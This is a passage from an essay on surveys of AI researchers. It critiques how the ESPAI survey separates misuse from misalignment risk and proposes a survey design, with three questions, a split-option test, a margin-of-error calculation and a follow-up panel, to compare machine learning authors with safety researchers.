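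The first conclusion relies too much on the ratings for false information and opinion manipulation. Those high ratings show that researchers worry about everyday harm, but they don't help determine whether humans or machines are the likelier cause of a disaster. The second conclusion doesn't account for the order of the graver scenarios. Respondents were more concerned about dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers, which might not cause a catastrophe, than about the one scenario that was certain to end in one. This is modest evidence that machine learning authors rank misuse above misalignment even among serious risks. The evidence would be stronger if the scenario had specified that the dangerous groups use their tools.

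Grace replied to van Erven that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is reasonable, but the ESPAI does not connect its questions about total risk to its questions about individual dangers.

### A question both groups could answer

A fair comparison would need a shared definition first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people use "doom" for anything from extinction to the collapse of civilisation, and that no standard method exists for estimating its probability. A survey could set its own threshold and put three questions to machine learning authors and safety researchers in the same month:

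1. What is the probability that, by the end of 2056, AI plays a necessary part in killing at least 10% of the people then alive, or in permanently depriving most people of any say in how they live, whether to AI systems or to other humans?
2. Suppose this has happened. Divide 100% among four causes: AI systems acted against the intentions of the people who built or ran them; people used AI to kill or destroy; a ruler, company or group used AI to gain or keep lasting control; or something else.
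3. How much concern does each of the same four causes deserve over the same period, counting only harm below that threshold?

The phrase "to other humans" makes clear that a permanent dictatorship counts, which is uncertain in the ESPAI's extinction question. Sorting disasters by who intended the harm would settle most overlaps, including whether a virus counts as misuse or misalignment. When a dictator loses control of an AI system while using it to seize power, the first cause applies if the system ends up in charge, and the third applies if the dictator does.

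Multiplying each person's answers to the first two questions would give their absolute probability for each cause. The third question would measure concern about everyday harms separately from catastrophes. People who answer 0% to the first question can't sensibly answer the second, so the results should include a count of these people, not a guess at how they would have divided the risk.

The survey could also test how the list of options affects the answers. A random half of the machine learning authors would see misalignment as one option, as above, and the other half would see it split into a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of influence and the pursuit of the wrong measures. If the three parts add up to more than the single option, the difference is due to splitting the option.

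The numbers needed are realistic. If individual shares have a standard deviation of 25 points, 100 safety researchers and 1,000 machine learning authors would give a margin of error on the gap between the groups of

1.96 × 25 × √(1/100 + 1/1,000) ≈ 5

points. That is precise enough to distinguish a group that attributes half of the risk to misalignment from one that attributes a third.

Asking the same people again two or three years later would help with the selection problem. Some of the machine learning authors will have moved into safety research by then. If they had already given misalignment a large share before they moved, their concern came before the move. If the share they gave it rose only afterwards, and by more than it did among colleagues who stayed, working on the subject probably changed their minds.
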